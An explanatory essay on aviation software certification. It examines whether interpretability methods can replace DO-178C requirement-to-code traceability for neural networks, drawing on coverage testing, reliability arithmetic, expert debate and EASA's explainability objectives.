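# Whether interpretability can restore code-level traceability for neural networks in certification

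## What code traceability does, and where a neural network breaks it

Certifiers of conventional safety-critical software rely on links between requirements and code. Interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs, cannot fully restore these links. For trained networks of practical size, no published method links every requirement to the weights that implement it and every weight back to a requirement. Interpretability evidence can partly fill this gap, mostly for small networks or single well-defined functions, but certifiers have to rely on testing, data records and operating limits for the rest.

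In certification, an authority such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepts that an aircraft and its equipment meet the safety rules. For airborne software, developers usually base their case on DO-178C, a standard that the US body RTCA published in 2011 and its European counterpart EUROCAE issues as ED-12C. The standard sets no target failure rate for code. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) explain in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* that this is because the statistical methods used for physical devices do not work for software, and nobody can test every possible input. Certifiers therefore examine how requirements, code and tests relate to each other. Traceability is the documented two-way linking of requirements, design, code and tests.

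How much evidence a developer owes depends on the assurance level, which follows from how severe a failure would be. Level A covers software whose failure could be catastrophic, and the demands ease through B and C to D. (A level E exists for software with no effect on safety.)

### From system requirement to object code

The chain begins with system requirements, which state what a system on the aircraft must do. Engineers use these to write high-level requirements for the software, which state how it must behave at its boundary with the rest of the system. High-level requirements are usually too general to code from, so engineers refine them, together with a software architecture, into low-level requirements. A programmer must be able to write source code from a low-level requirement "without further information", a phrase that *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl,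 2018) quotes from DO-178C. A compiler then turns the source code into the object code that the aircraft's computer runs. Test cases link to both high-level and low-level requirements.

Reviewers can follow every traceability link in both directions, to see where a requirement ended up or why a piece of code is there. Aravantinos and Diehl describe a typical trace as a comment above a function with a requirement's number in it, which an engineer has looked up and typed in. The comment doesn't prove anything about the code, but writing it forces the engineer to think of a justification, which a second person can then dispute.

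Design work always adds detail that no higher requirement mentions, such as a timer that ignores a flickering sensor. Engineers record this detail as a derived requirement and test it like any other. They also pass it to the people who assess the safety of the whole system, since nobody upstream asked for it. Code that traces to no requirement at all is extraneous, and Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, notes that it counts as a certification finding even when it works correctly. One kind is dead code, which is left behind by a development error and can never run in operation.

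Reading the comments will not find all such code. Engineers therefore run the tests that they wrote from the requirements and measure how much of the code structure those tests executed. Hayhurst and colleagues wrote about DO-178B, the predecessor standard, but DO-178C keeps its three measures of structural coverage:

- Statement coverage, for levels A to C: the tests execute every statement at least once.
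- Decision coverage, for levels A and B: every decision in the code comes out both true and false at least once.
- Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), for level A only: every condition inside a decision also takes both values, and the tests show that each condition can change the outcome on its own.

Tests need to be written from the requirements before code coverage is measured. A programmer who wrote tests from the code to raise the coverage percentage would tend to treat whatever the code does as correct, and would never notice a requirement that nobody had implemented. When requirements-based tests leave some code unexecuted, either a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code contains an unintended function, meaning behaviour that no requirement specifies.

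At Level A, engineers must also separately verify any compiler-generated object code that does not trace directly to a source statement. Hayhurst and colleagues cite an estimate that tests which execute every source statement of logic-heavy code may execute 75% or less of the statements at object level.

### One line of code and its four tests

Take a warning that must sound when the landing gear is up, altitude is low and thrust is low. With invented identifiers, the chain looks like this:

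```
SYS-7      Warn the crew of an approach with the landing gear up.
HLR-12     Sound the gear warning when the gear is up AND
           altitude is low AND thrust is low.
LLR-12.3   Set gear_warning to true if gear_up, altitude_low and
           thrust_low are all true; otherwise set it to false.
```

-- [LLR-12.3]
gear_warning := gear_up and altitude_low and thrust_low;

Tests 1 to 4 trace to LLR-12.3
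```

Hayhurst and colleagues give the minimum MC/DC set for a decision of this form, three conditions joined by AND:

| Test | Gear up | Altitude low | Thrust low | Expected warning | What the test adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | true | on | The warning sounds when it should |
| 2 | false | true | true | off | Gear position matters on its own |
| 3 | true | false | true | off | Altitude matters on its own |
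| 4 | true | true | false | off | Thrust matters on its own |

Test 1 alone executes the line, which gives full statement coverage. Tests 1 and 2 together give decision coverage, but code that left out altitude and thrust, and contained only `gear_warning := gear_up`, would pass both. Tests 3 and 4 catch that mistake.

MC/DC needs at least *n* + 1 tests for a decision with *n* separate conditions, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. With three conditions, that is four tests instead of eight. But Hayhurst and colleagues tabulate the level A software of five airborne units, in which two decisions had 36 conditions or more. Testing every combination of 36 conditions would take about 69 billion tests, or nearly 22 years at a hundred tests a second.

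Suppose someone left in a statement that silences the warning whenever a maintenance flag is set. No requirement mentions the flag, so no requirements-based test sets it. The coverage report then lists the statement as unexecuted, and an engineer has to explain it or remove it.

The method has limits even for conventional code, because the four tests do not check that "low" means the right altitude. Hayhurst and colleagues show that, for a comparison against an altitude of 2,500, test values of 25 and 32,000 satisfy MC/DC even though the code could switch at almost any altitude between them and still pass. A careful tester also tests 2,499, 2,500 and 2,501. An engineer still has to judge whether the software is fit for use, with traceability and coverage as support.

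The gear warning is enough to show the five uses of traceability, which make a yardstick for any evidence that an applicant offers in its place:

1. Showing that every requirement is implemented. If HLR-12 had no code beneath it, the missing link would expose a forgotten function.
2. Showing that nothing lacks a requirement. The maintenance flag fails here.
3. Showing that tests are sufficient. The line needs four tests at level A, and two would have let a serious error through.
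4. Showing where a fault or change has its effect. If the manufacturer redefines low thrust, the links list the design, code and tests to revisit.
5. Letting an independent reviewer check all this, without having to take the developer's word for it.

NASA's Software Engineering Handbook gives the first two as the reason for tracing in both directions and recommends using the same links to judge the impact of a changed requirement. Aravantinos and Diehl stress the value of traceability to assessors.

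### The same rule as a single neuron

A neuron, the basic unit of a neural network, multiplies each of its inputs by a number (a weight), adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces a negative sum with zero and leaves any other sum alone. The gear rule then becomes

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2)

where x₁ is 1 if the gear is up and 0 if it is down, x₂ and x₃ do the same for low altitude and low thrust, and any positive output sounds the warning. If all three conditions hold, the output is 3 − 2 = 1. If two hold, it is 0. With one or none, the sum is negative and ReLU makes it 0. A reviewer can check all eight input combinations in a minute or so, and can even write trace links: each weight of 1 belongs to one named condition, and the −2 stands for the word AND.

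However, the line of code that multiplies, adds and applies ReLU is the same for any neuron with three inputs. The rule is now in four numbers, the three weights and the bias, instead of in the code. If the bias were −1, the warning would sound whenever any two conditions held, even though the code would be the same.

Structural coverage would do little to expose a wrong bias. One input is enough to execute the line. If the programmer codes ReLU as a decision on whether the sum is above zero, that decision has a single condition, so two tests satisfy MC/DC, one with all inputs 1 and one with all inputs 0. A neuron with the wrong bias of −1 passes both. The four tests in the table would still expose the error, but MC/DC no longer requires them.

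The review by eye also depends on the inputs being exactly 0 or 1. Three inputs of 0.7 add up to 2.1 and set off the warning, which may not be intended. Engineers call the declared conditions under which a learned component is meant to work its operational design domain (ODD), and any claim about the component's behavior holds only under those conditions.

### What goes missing when the weights are learned

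In a real network, a training algorithm sets the weights, not a person. It adjusts them over many passes through a set of examples until the errors are small. For the gear rule, it might stop at weights of 0.8, 1.3 and 0.9 with a bias of −2.4. These numbers give the right answer on all eight inputs, but no requirement explains why the second weight is 1.3.

A reviewer can check all eight cases for the single neuron, but cannot check every case for even a tiny network that reads images. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), an FAA-sponsored study of a hypothetical system, uses a network that takes a runway image shrunk to 128 pixels, passes it through layers of 16, 8 and 8 neurons, and outputs the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading. The network has 2,290 weights and biases, fitted to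 179,327 simulated images. On test images, the squared error is between 2.7 and 3.7 for morning, afternoon and overcast scenes, and 15.7 at night. In traced code, an engineer investigating a night-time fault would go from the failed test to the requirement, and from there to a few lines of code. In this network, every image goes through the same 2,290 weights and biases, and nobody has labelled any of them as handling night scenes. Networks that work on full camera images commonly have millions of weights and biases.

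The lack of low-level requirements is a deeper problem than the count. Aravantinos and Diehl argue that a function worth giving to a neural network generally cannot have low-level requirements. If engineers could break "recognise obstacles in an urban setting" into steps precise enough to code from, they would code it. They use a network because decades of hand-coding computer vision gave worse results. On this view, traceability breaks because of the kind of function, and a more readable network would not by itself supply the missing requirements. Aravantinos and Diehl propose replacing low-level requirements with the training data, the network's architecture and the training settings, because the training software needs them to produce the network.

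Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, instead treat the trained network itself as the low-level requirements, because it is a list of simple arithmetic operations from which a programmer can write code directly. This makes the code easy to trace to the low-level requirements, but nobody can trace particular weights to particular high-level requirements, or review the weights for accuracy and consistency. This is not a problem at level D, where the objectives for low-level requirements do not apply, and Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that a developer can meet every level D objective today. They also consider storing the weights as a configuration file, which DO-178C permits, but reject this option because the developer would have to verify all the behaviour that results from the file's contents.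 That is practical for a short table of settings but infeasible for a large network.

The arrangement first becomes difficult to apply at level C. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) applies level C to networks that read airport signs. It treats the trained networks as the low-level requirements, so it counts the objective of developing those requirements as met, and it uses tests of the networks as evidence that they comply with the high-level requirements. Level C also requires statement coverage, but the paper acknowledges that coverage of a network's source code is not representative and leaves the matter outside its scope.

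Inference code, the program that runs a trained network, consists of loops that multiply and add in the same order for every input. Every picture goes through every layer and so executes every line. Where the programmer has coded ReLU as a decision, a single picture will normally produce both outcomes, because it drives some neurons above zero and others below. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which one randomly picked input reached 100% code coverage. The figure is correct, but a certifier can learn almost nothing from it. In the gear program, an unexecuted statement pointed to the maintenance flag. In a network, an equivalent unwanted behaviour would be spread over weights that every test already uses, so no unexecuted line would reveal it.

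A neural network undermines the second of the five uses most, because it has no individual items that can be traced back to a requirement. The first is still possible in a weaker form, since tests can show that the network meets a requirement on the inputs tried, but not where or how it does so. Engineers no longer have a measure of whether the tests are sufficient. Changes are hard to contain, because retraining to fix the night images may alter every weight and therefore the daytime behaviour. An independent reviewer can rerun the tests and inspect the training data, but cannot read the design.

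Dmitriev and colleagues assume that tracing weights to functions is practically impossible and do not try it. Interpretability researchers try in two main ways. A post-hoc explanation is computed after training to account for a model's output, such as a heat map of the pixels that contributed most to a detection. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network's internal features and computations produce its outputs. A feature is a pattern in the network's internal activity that represents something, such as a runway edge.

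An account of either sort can look sensible and be wrong. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the model actually computes. An account can also be correct but explain very little. Explanatory coverage is the share of a model's components, computations or inputs that an explanation accounts for. It is unrelated to structural coverage, so a network can have 100% structural coverage and no explanatory coverage. The second use of traceability depends heavily on explanatory coverage, because if a faithful account covers only half of a network, the other half could still contain an unintended function.

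### How the standards committee and certification engineers put it

In 2021, a joint committee of SAE International, which writes aerospace standards, and EUROCAE published a review of existing aviation standards for software, hardware and systems under two numbers, AIR6988 and ER-022. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) is meant to assess whether those standards are compatible with a typical machine-learning development. EUROCAE's notice for its edition, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Safety-Related Systems Statement of concerns* (2021), describes the review more bluntly, as a gap analysis of how and why existing standards "cannot be reliably used".

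*ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), a set of committee slides for an FAA meeting, draws three contrasts between conventional software and machine learning. Conventional engineering starts from knowledge written down as requirements and models, whereas machine learning starts from data. People design conventional software for other people to read and audit, but humans cannot directly understand a trained model's design. Finally, source code traces to functional requirements, while the low-level design that the machine develops is "not directly traceable to functional needs". The word "directly" leaves some room for an indirect route, which interpretability evidence would have to provide.

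Engineers who take such systems through approval at Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace describe much the same thing in *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025). They point out that intent emerges from training rather than from "shall" statements, that weights people cannot interpret limit the direct trace links an engineer can record, and that one test case can yield full coverage. They add two concerns that traceability never had to address: how the model behaves on data unlike its training data, and whether the version on the aircraft's small computer still matches the one trained on large machines.

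Bezzecchi and colleagues also note that a trained network's outputs are neither random nor unpredictable, and that similar inputs get consistent responses. Zietsman attributes the failure of DO-178C largely to non-determinism. That explanation fits chatbots that pick their words by sampling, but not a frozen network that estimates a heading. Such a network is as repeatable as the gear warning, but no person has written down in advance a reason for each part of its computation.

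That lack has not prevented approval at the lower assurance levels. Collins Aerospace replaced a computationally heavy algorithm with a compact neural network in a level D function that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, who stay in charge. The company submitted a description of the network and its ODD, the training data and process, and test results against the requirements. The FAA agreed a means of compliance on that basis, without relaxing the usual rigour. EASA, whose guidance adds its own explainability objectives, does not currently accept learned components at levels A or B.

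The FAA has told industry which properties of a trained model it wants evidence for. Bezzecchi and colleagues list them as precision, intended and unintended behaviour, expected error, confidence, sensitivity to small input changes, and completeness of the data. All of these concern behaviour or data, and none is a link from a requirement to a part of the model. The list also defines unintended behaviour as the model's output on inputs outside its ODD, which is narrower than the older idea of an unintended function. A network that finds the runway by the shadow of a hangar, on a clear day well inside its ODD, is doing something that no requirement asks for, but this would not count as unintended behaviour under the FAA's definition.

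The committee's standard for machine learning, ARP6983/ED-324, is meant to close the gap for levels C and D. In August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 ballot comments and aimed to publish in June 2026. By then, Zietsman was giving December 2026 as the target. For levels A and B, where DO-178 requires the most traceability, Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee has not agreed on any initial guidance.

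## Why some engineers call explanation a condition of approval, and why others do not

Engineers disagree about whether a network that nobody can trace needs some other explanation of its inner workings before an authority approves it. Part of the disagreement comes from confusing three claims. The first is that explanation is necessary, so no authority should approve a network without it. The second is that it is sufficient, so a good enough explanation would justify approval. The third is only that it is useful, because it helps people find faults and do their jobs. Writers often use evidence that explanation is useful to argue that it is necessary, which needs a much stronger argument.

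The argument for necessity has four steps:

1. Nobody can follow a requirement into the weights, so a reviewer cannot judge the design by reading it.
2. Testing cannot show that dangerous errors are rare enough.
3. Good results on a held-out test set (examples kept back from training) do not show that the network works for the right reasons, because a coincidence in the data can produce the same results.
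4. Since neither reading nor testing gives enough confidence, the rest has to come from evidence about the inside of the network.

Step 1 follows from the way training sets the weights. The other three need more examination.

### Three billion hours of testing

The usual target for civil transport aircraft is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour of operation. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met the target would have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years. The target formally excludes software faults, but they consider it unreasonable to exempt software when engineers quantify every other risk.

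Suppose that a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). To claim with 95% confidence that λ is below 10⁻⁹, a tester needs a failure-free run so long that a system failing at exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of achieving it:

e^(−10⁻⁹ × T) = 0.05

T = −ln(0.05) / 10⁻⁹ ≈ 3 / 10⁻⁹ = 3,000,000,000 hours

That is about 342,000 years. Ten thousand copies running in parallel would still need 34 years, and one failure would make the test longer.

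Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also published in 1993, uses the same constant-rate model with a target ten times stricter, a 10⁻⁹ chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. One copy of a system that met this target would run for ten billion hours, on average, before failing. Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by considering what an observer should believe after a failure-free test. An observer with no prior opinion should give even odds that the system will run for as long again without failing. Someone who wants even odds on a million hours, but will only test for a thousand, essentially has to believe in the million hours before the test starts. That belief needs some basis other than testing, and supporters of step 4 want explanation to provide it.

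Faster computers do not solve the problem for networks that process video. At ten images a second, three billion hours amounts to about 10¹⁴ images, some 600 million times the number used to train Paul and colleagues' runway alignment network. The images would also have to resemble what the aircraft meets in service. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* that, for image classification in an open environment, showing this resemblance is uncertain at best and may be impossible.

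However, the result depends heavily on the target failure rate. At 10⁻⁵ per hour, the same formula gives 300,000 hours, which a hundred copies could complete in about four months. Step 2 is therefore very strong for functions whose failure could be catastrophic and much weaker for those at lower assurance levels.

### The right answer for the wrong reason

Delseny and colleagues cite a well-known classifier that was meant to distinguish wolves from huskies but had learned to detect snow in the background. If the test photographs come from the same source as the training photographs, the wolves in them will also tend to stand in snow, and the classifier will score well. That score is little evidence of how it would classify a husky in snow. The network that finds a runway by the shadow of a hangar has the same fault, and would pass any test at airports where the hangar is in the usual place.

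In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, the philosophers of science Kästner and Crook discuss CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text from the internet. When researchers stuck a paper label with the word "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Kästner and Crook argue that ordinary reliability testing would not have led anyone to expect this. A heat map highlighting the label would not have shown why the label outweighed the apple. Researchers found the explanation inside the model, in neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Kästner and Crook call this kind of study "a necessary complementary strategy" to testing, because testers usually cannot try every input.

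These cases support step 3, but step 4 does not follow from them. Both faults show up in ordinary behaviour once someone thinks of the right input. A tester can photograph wolves on grass, and somebody did put a label on an apple. An internal account is useful because testers lack a way to know which inputs to try, and it can suggest some. Explanation would be necessary only if an internal account revealed dangerous faults that testers would not think of. That is plausible, but an account that covers a small part of the network could miss those faults too.

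### Who calls it a condition

Claims that certification requires explanation are easier to find than arguments for them. In *ML meets aerospace*, Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024) mention in passing "the explainability and transparency required for certification" as something that explanation tools could improve. They then work through the example of a network that identifies which lamp is connected to a socket in an aircraft, so that the right software can control it. For emergency lighting, where a common fault could put out all the lights, they rely on redundant parts of dissimilar design rather than on an explanation of the network.

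Delseny and colleagues give a more careful version. They wrote their white paper for DEEL, a French and Canadian research programme on dependable and explainable learning, with contributors from Airbus, Thales, Renault, the French railways and others. They list eight properties that they consider, taken together, "necessary (but not sufficient)" for machine learning in their industries. Explainability is one of them, along with others such as data quality, robustness and auditability. They define understanding as the ability to draw conclusions about a system's behaviour without relying on experiments, which a certifier needs when the experiments would take 342,000 years.

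In the same white paper, Delseny and colleagues also warn that nobody can guarantee that a network can be explained accurately, and that engineers lack concrete methods to show that an explanation is correct. They list how far certification needs explainability, if at all, as an open challenge. Engineers who cite the white paper as calling explanation a strict prerequisite omit these caveats.

### Rudin's stronger demand

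In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that developers should use models that people can understand as built, instead of adding explanations to models that people cannot understand. By an explanation, she means a second, simpler model that imitates the first. A perfect imitation would make the first model unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the first model 90% of the time is wrong about it in the remaining cases, and users do not know which cases those are. Even complete agreement on outputs would not show that the two models use the same information.

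Rudin also denies that developers have to give up accuracy to get a readable model. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, but a model with three rules about age and past crimes predicts equally well. When she worked to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained far more from interpreting the results and correcting the data.

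*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates the rule she draws from this, that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision unless they can prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. The rule would keep black boxes out of nearly all such decisions. It is also hard to satisfy, because failing to find such an interpretable model does not prove that none exists.

Rudin's evidence is strongest for tables of named quantities, such as age or number of arrests. A pixel has no such meaning on its own, and she makes a weaker claim for computer vision, that developers can build in "some forms of interpretability" without losing accuracy. Her objection to imitation models does not apply directly to mechanistic interpretability, which examines the network itself, though a researcher using it could be exactly right about one part of a network and know nothing about the rest.

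### Accuracy first, and the record of ordinary code

Some of the best-known objections come from medicine. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, the philosopher Alex London (2019) points out that doctors have long used effective treatments without knowing how they work, and argues that demonstrated accuracy should count for more than explanation. This applies only partly to aviation, because a clinical trial with a few thousand patients can measure an error rate of one in a hundred, but no trial can measure one failure in a billion hours. London's argument is therefore a good reason not to require explanation at the lower assurance levels, but it is weak at level A.

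*The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that current methods cannot reliably explain individual decisions to a doctor or patient, and recommends thorough validation instead. This objection applies to heat maps and other methods that explain one output at a time, and does not rule out an account of how a network works in general.

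Another objection is that review of ordinary code misses errors too. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler quote a British regulator who admitted that there were limits to what anyone could verify about the software of the Airbus A320, which the authorities had certified. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. They also conclude that evidence about the development method alone supports "only modest claims". If a method has produced a sufficiently reliable system in ten projects out of ten, and an observer knows nothing else, their formula gives a probability of 11/12 that the next project will succeed too.

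Traceability has never shown that software meets a target of 10⁻⁹, so it would be unfair to reject a network because its explanation cannot show this either. The comparison also helps supporters of explanation, because certifiers who accept imperfect code review as part of the evidence can accept an imperfect internal account of a network on the same terms. The remaining difference is that a reviewer can ask why any line of code is there but cannot usefully ask the same about most of a network's weights.

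### Guarding the network from outside

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, agree that testing cannot provide enough confidence and that engineers need to understand how a critical system works. But they consider this understanding infeasible for machine learning, so they do not make explanation a condition of approval and look for assurance in the surrounding system instead.

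Bloomfield and Rushby put the position more sharply in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (October 2025). They argue that engineers should treat learned components as "untrusted black boxes", check them from outside while they run, and aim for the safe use of AI instead of trying to make the AI itself safe. Where possible, the checks should be done by conventional software, which engineers can assure because they know exactly how it works.

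For a network that estimates an aircraft's distance from the runway centreline, a guard could calculate the same distance from a satellite position and the runway's surveyed coordinates, and disconnect the network if the two distances differed by more than a few metres. This would make the network's errors less dangerous. Aviation standards let developers take such protection into account when they assign an assurance level, and at a lower level the amount of testing may become practical again.

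This works well when a simple guard can recognise a dangerous output. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that a guard may itself need AI when the task is perception, because conventional software cannot tell whether there is a vehicle on the runway. The two networks must then fail independently, and Butler and Finelli show how hard that is to establish. Two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours should fail together about once in ten billion hours if their failures are independent. If they actually fail together once in ten million hours, a hundred years of testing would probably not reveal it.

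Experience gives little reason to assume that separately developed systems fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which 27 separately written versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are difficult for everyone. Fog that makes one camera network fail may well make another fail too. An internal account showing that the two networks rely on different cues would therefore be useful, even to an engineer who had given up on explaining either one completely.

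### What approval has required so far

The FAA accepted the Collins Aerospace network at level D on its documentation and test results, so explanation is not necessary for approval at that level in current practice. At levels A and B there is no approval to learn from. The case for requiring explanation is strongest at those levels, because testing falls furthest short there, but it still depends on whether a guard could make explanation unnecessary.

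None of these writers claims that explanation is sufficient for approval, and it could not be, because the gear-warning neuron with the wrong bias is fully explained and still wrong. Even a complete explanation of a network would not establish whether the requirements are right or whether the aircraft's computer runs the network correctly.

The claim that explanations are useful has the broadest support, though their usefulness depends on who receives them. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, explainability helps developers investigate unexpected results and "supports certification". Delseny and colleagues say it also helps accident investigators, who must find the cause and extent of a failure, and doctors, who need reasons before they accept a diagnosis. But they think a pilot with seconds to take over from a failing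 system needs to know what the system does, where its limits are and what to do next, and that an account of the network's internal logic could even hinder the pilot.

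## What aviation guidance asks explanations to show

EASA published its explainability objectives in March 2024, in Issue 02 of its *Concept Paper: guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. In them, it asks applicants to identify who needs an explanation and why, to choose methods that meet the need, and to monitor and record what the component does in service, but not to trace requirements to weights.

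The Concept Paper is not law, and EASA says it is not yet "definitive or detailed guidance". But EASA can apply it to a project through a Certification Review Item, a formal record of a point that the authority and the applicant have to settle. For many objectives, EASA gives an "anticipated means of compliance", a way of meeting the objective that it expects to accept.

EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" on how an application produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. Development explainability (objectives EXP-01 to EXP-09) serves engineers, certification authorities and safety investigators, who want to know how the model works inside. Operational explainability (EXP-10 to EXP-19) serves users such as pilots and air traffic controllers.

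### Who needs an explanation, and why

Suppose a company wants approval for a network like the one in the runway alignment study, but only to show pilots their distance from the centreline, at level C. Under EXP-01, the company lists everyone, apart from the end users, who will need an explanation at any point in the system's life, along with their roles, responsibilities and expected expertise. The list might include the engineers who train the network, the EASA specialist who reviews it, and an investigator who has to reconstruct an incident years later.

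Under EXP-02, the company describes what each of these people needs to know. EASA expects explanations to support at least three goals: a stronger link between input and output, the detection of residual bias, and the absence of unintended behaviours.

To strengthen the input-output link, an engineer might show that the distance estimate depends on the painted centreline and not on the grass beside it. Elsewhere in the Concept Paper, EASA lists establishing "causal relationships" between input and output as a reason for wanting explanations. An engineer could look for such a relationship by shifting only the centreline in an image and checking that the estimate changes by the right amount. Even a perfect result would not link a requirement to any weights, because the test only links pixels to an estimate.

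Residual bias is bias that remains after training. EASA wants applicants to look for it in the trained model, in the inference model (the version that runs on the aircraft), or in both. A network that finds the runway by the shadow of a hangar has residual bias. Since the goal is only to detect bias, a method that revealed the network's reliance on the shadow would meet it, even if the method missed other biases.

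The absence of unintended behaviours is much harder to show, because it is a claim about everything the network does. This goal is also the closest to the second use of traceability, showing that nothing lacks a requirement. An explanation of the network's internals could establish it only if its coverage were nearly complete, but EASA sets no minimum coverage and asks only that explanations support the goal. An applicant could argue that ten sensible heat maps do so, and a certifier could reply that ten images are very little evidence of how the network treats all the others. EXP-02 gives them no way to settle the disagreement.

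### Methods for the whole model and for one output

Under EXP-03, the company identifies and documents the methods that will meet these needs. Some methods explain the whole model, which EASA calls the item level, and others explain a single output. EASA refers applicants to *CoDANN II* (2021), its joint study with Daedalean, a developer of aircraft vision systems, for examples. *CoDANN II* has a chapter on explainability and a detailed case study of a network that detects other aircraft. The methods EASA takes from it are for convolutional networks, which process an image by sliding small patterns of weights, called filters, across it.

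| Method | What it explains | What an engineer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Filter visualisation | Whole model | Pictures of the filters |
| Maximally activating inputs | Whole model | The images that produce the strongest response in a chosen neuron |
| Generative methods | Whole model | Artificial images made to produce a chosen response |
| Local approximation | One output | A simpler model that imitates the network near one input |
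| Activation visualisation | One output | The responses of the neurons to one image |
| Saliency map | One output | A heat map of the pixels that most affected the output |

None of these methods starts from a requirement. If a neuron responds most strongly to images with runway markings, an engineer may guess that it detects markings. The engineer would still have to show that the network uses this neuron to estimate distance, and find out what else contributes to the estimate.

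EASA calls the list illustrative and expects research to produce better methods, which may lead to further objectives. None of EXP-01 to EXP-09 explicitly requires evidence that an explanation is faithful. A certifier who wants such evidence can point to the word "reliable" in EASA's definition of explainability, but the definition includes no way to measure reliability.

### Monitoring and recording

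EXP-04 to EXP-08 are more about measuring and monitoring the system than explaining it. Under EXP-04, the system must indicate how confident it is in its output. It must also monitor whether its inputs stay within the ODD (EXP-05), whether its outputs stay within the expected performance limits (EXP-06), and whether its confidence stays high enough (EXP-07). EXP-08 adds the results of this monitoring to the recorded data.

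EASA asks for checks on both the range and the distribution of inputs. For example, low sun and a wet runway may each be within the declared limits even though the training data contain almost no images with both, and a check on range alone would miss this.

These monitors can warn a pilot that an estimate may be wrong, but they cannot show an engineer why. They can also miss a network that gives accurate estimates for the wrong reason. On a clear day, the network that relies on the hangar's shadow gets normal inputs, gives accurate outputs and has high confidence scores. If the airport then demolishes the hangar, the camera still shows a runway in good light, so the monitors may not trigger a warning even though the estimate is now wrong.

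EXP-09 covers recording, and EASA distinguishes three uses for the data. The operator needs it to manage day-to-day safety. The applicant needs it to detect problems across the fleet, such as inputs drifting away from the ODD. Accident investigators need enough data to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs. For an airborne system, EASA expects this data to be stored in crashworthy memory.

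EASA does not ask for a record of the network's internal activity. This may not matter for a frozen network, because an investigator with the exact inputs and the same software version can rerun the network and inspect every neuron. However, the input recording would have to keep the images at full quality, and the investigator would still need a way to interpret the neurons' activity.

### What pilots and controllers need

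For end users, EASA ties the need for explanation to the system's authority, which it ranks on a scale of AI levels separate from the assurance levels. A Level 1A system only improves what people perceive, and existing rules on cockpit design are enough. The runway display would probably be Level 1A. A Level 1B system helps a person choose what to do, and a Level 2 system can carry out actions itself while a person oversees it. At both of these levels, EASA wants explanations designed for the user's task.

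Under EXP-12, an explanation must help the user judge whether a decision or action is appropriate. The applicant decides how detailed the explanation should be (EXP-13) and when the user should receive it (EXP-15). For example, if a system can lower the landing gear, EASA thinks it should inform the crew before doing so, because the gear affects the aircraft's performance. In a time-critical situation, EASA sees no benefit in explaining a decision in real time. EASA counts what pilots learn about the system in training as "latent explainability", because they can use it to interpret what the system does.

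EXP-17 is the only one of the nineteen objectives that directly concerns whether an explanation is correct. The applicant should "ensure the validity of the specified explanation", but EASA gives no anticipated means of compliance. EASA allows applicants to reuse the methods from EXP-03 for end users, so a company could put a heat map in the cockpit, but it would have to find its own way to show that the heat map was valid.

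### Two admissions about explanation

EASA says that explanation depends on what it calls learning assurance, the planned evidence that a trained model behaves as intended, generalises to new data and is robust. It writes that "AI explainability is impractical" without the confidence this evidence provides. An applicant therefore cannot use a convincing account of the network's inner workings to make up for poor data or too few tests.

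This is circular, because EASA also expects explainability methods to support learning assurance. In practice, an applicant could first establish the network's performance, then use explanations to look for reasons to doubt it, and return to the data if they find any.

EASA also admits that learning assurance may not make a model's inner design transparent enough, particularly if the model is a neural network. Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design going down one side and verification coming up the other. For learning assurance, EASA adds a second V for data and training, which makes a W. An applicant could complete every step of the W and still have a network whose inner workings nobody can interpret. EXP-01 to EXP-03 are meant to help with this, but EASA names methods for them only as examples.

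### When the black box stays closed

EASA expects that some applicants will be unable to open the "AI black box" far enough to meet every objective, and it provides safety risk mitigation as a fallback. Under SRM-01, the applicant judges whether the remaining risk requires another layer of protection, taking into account how fully it has met the explainability and learning assurance objectives, any in-service experience, the AI level and how critical the component is.

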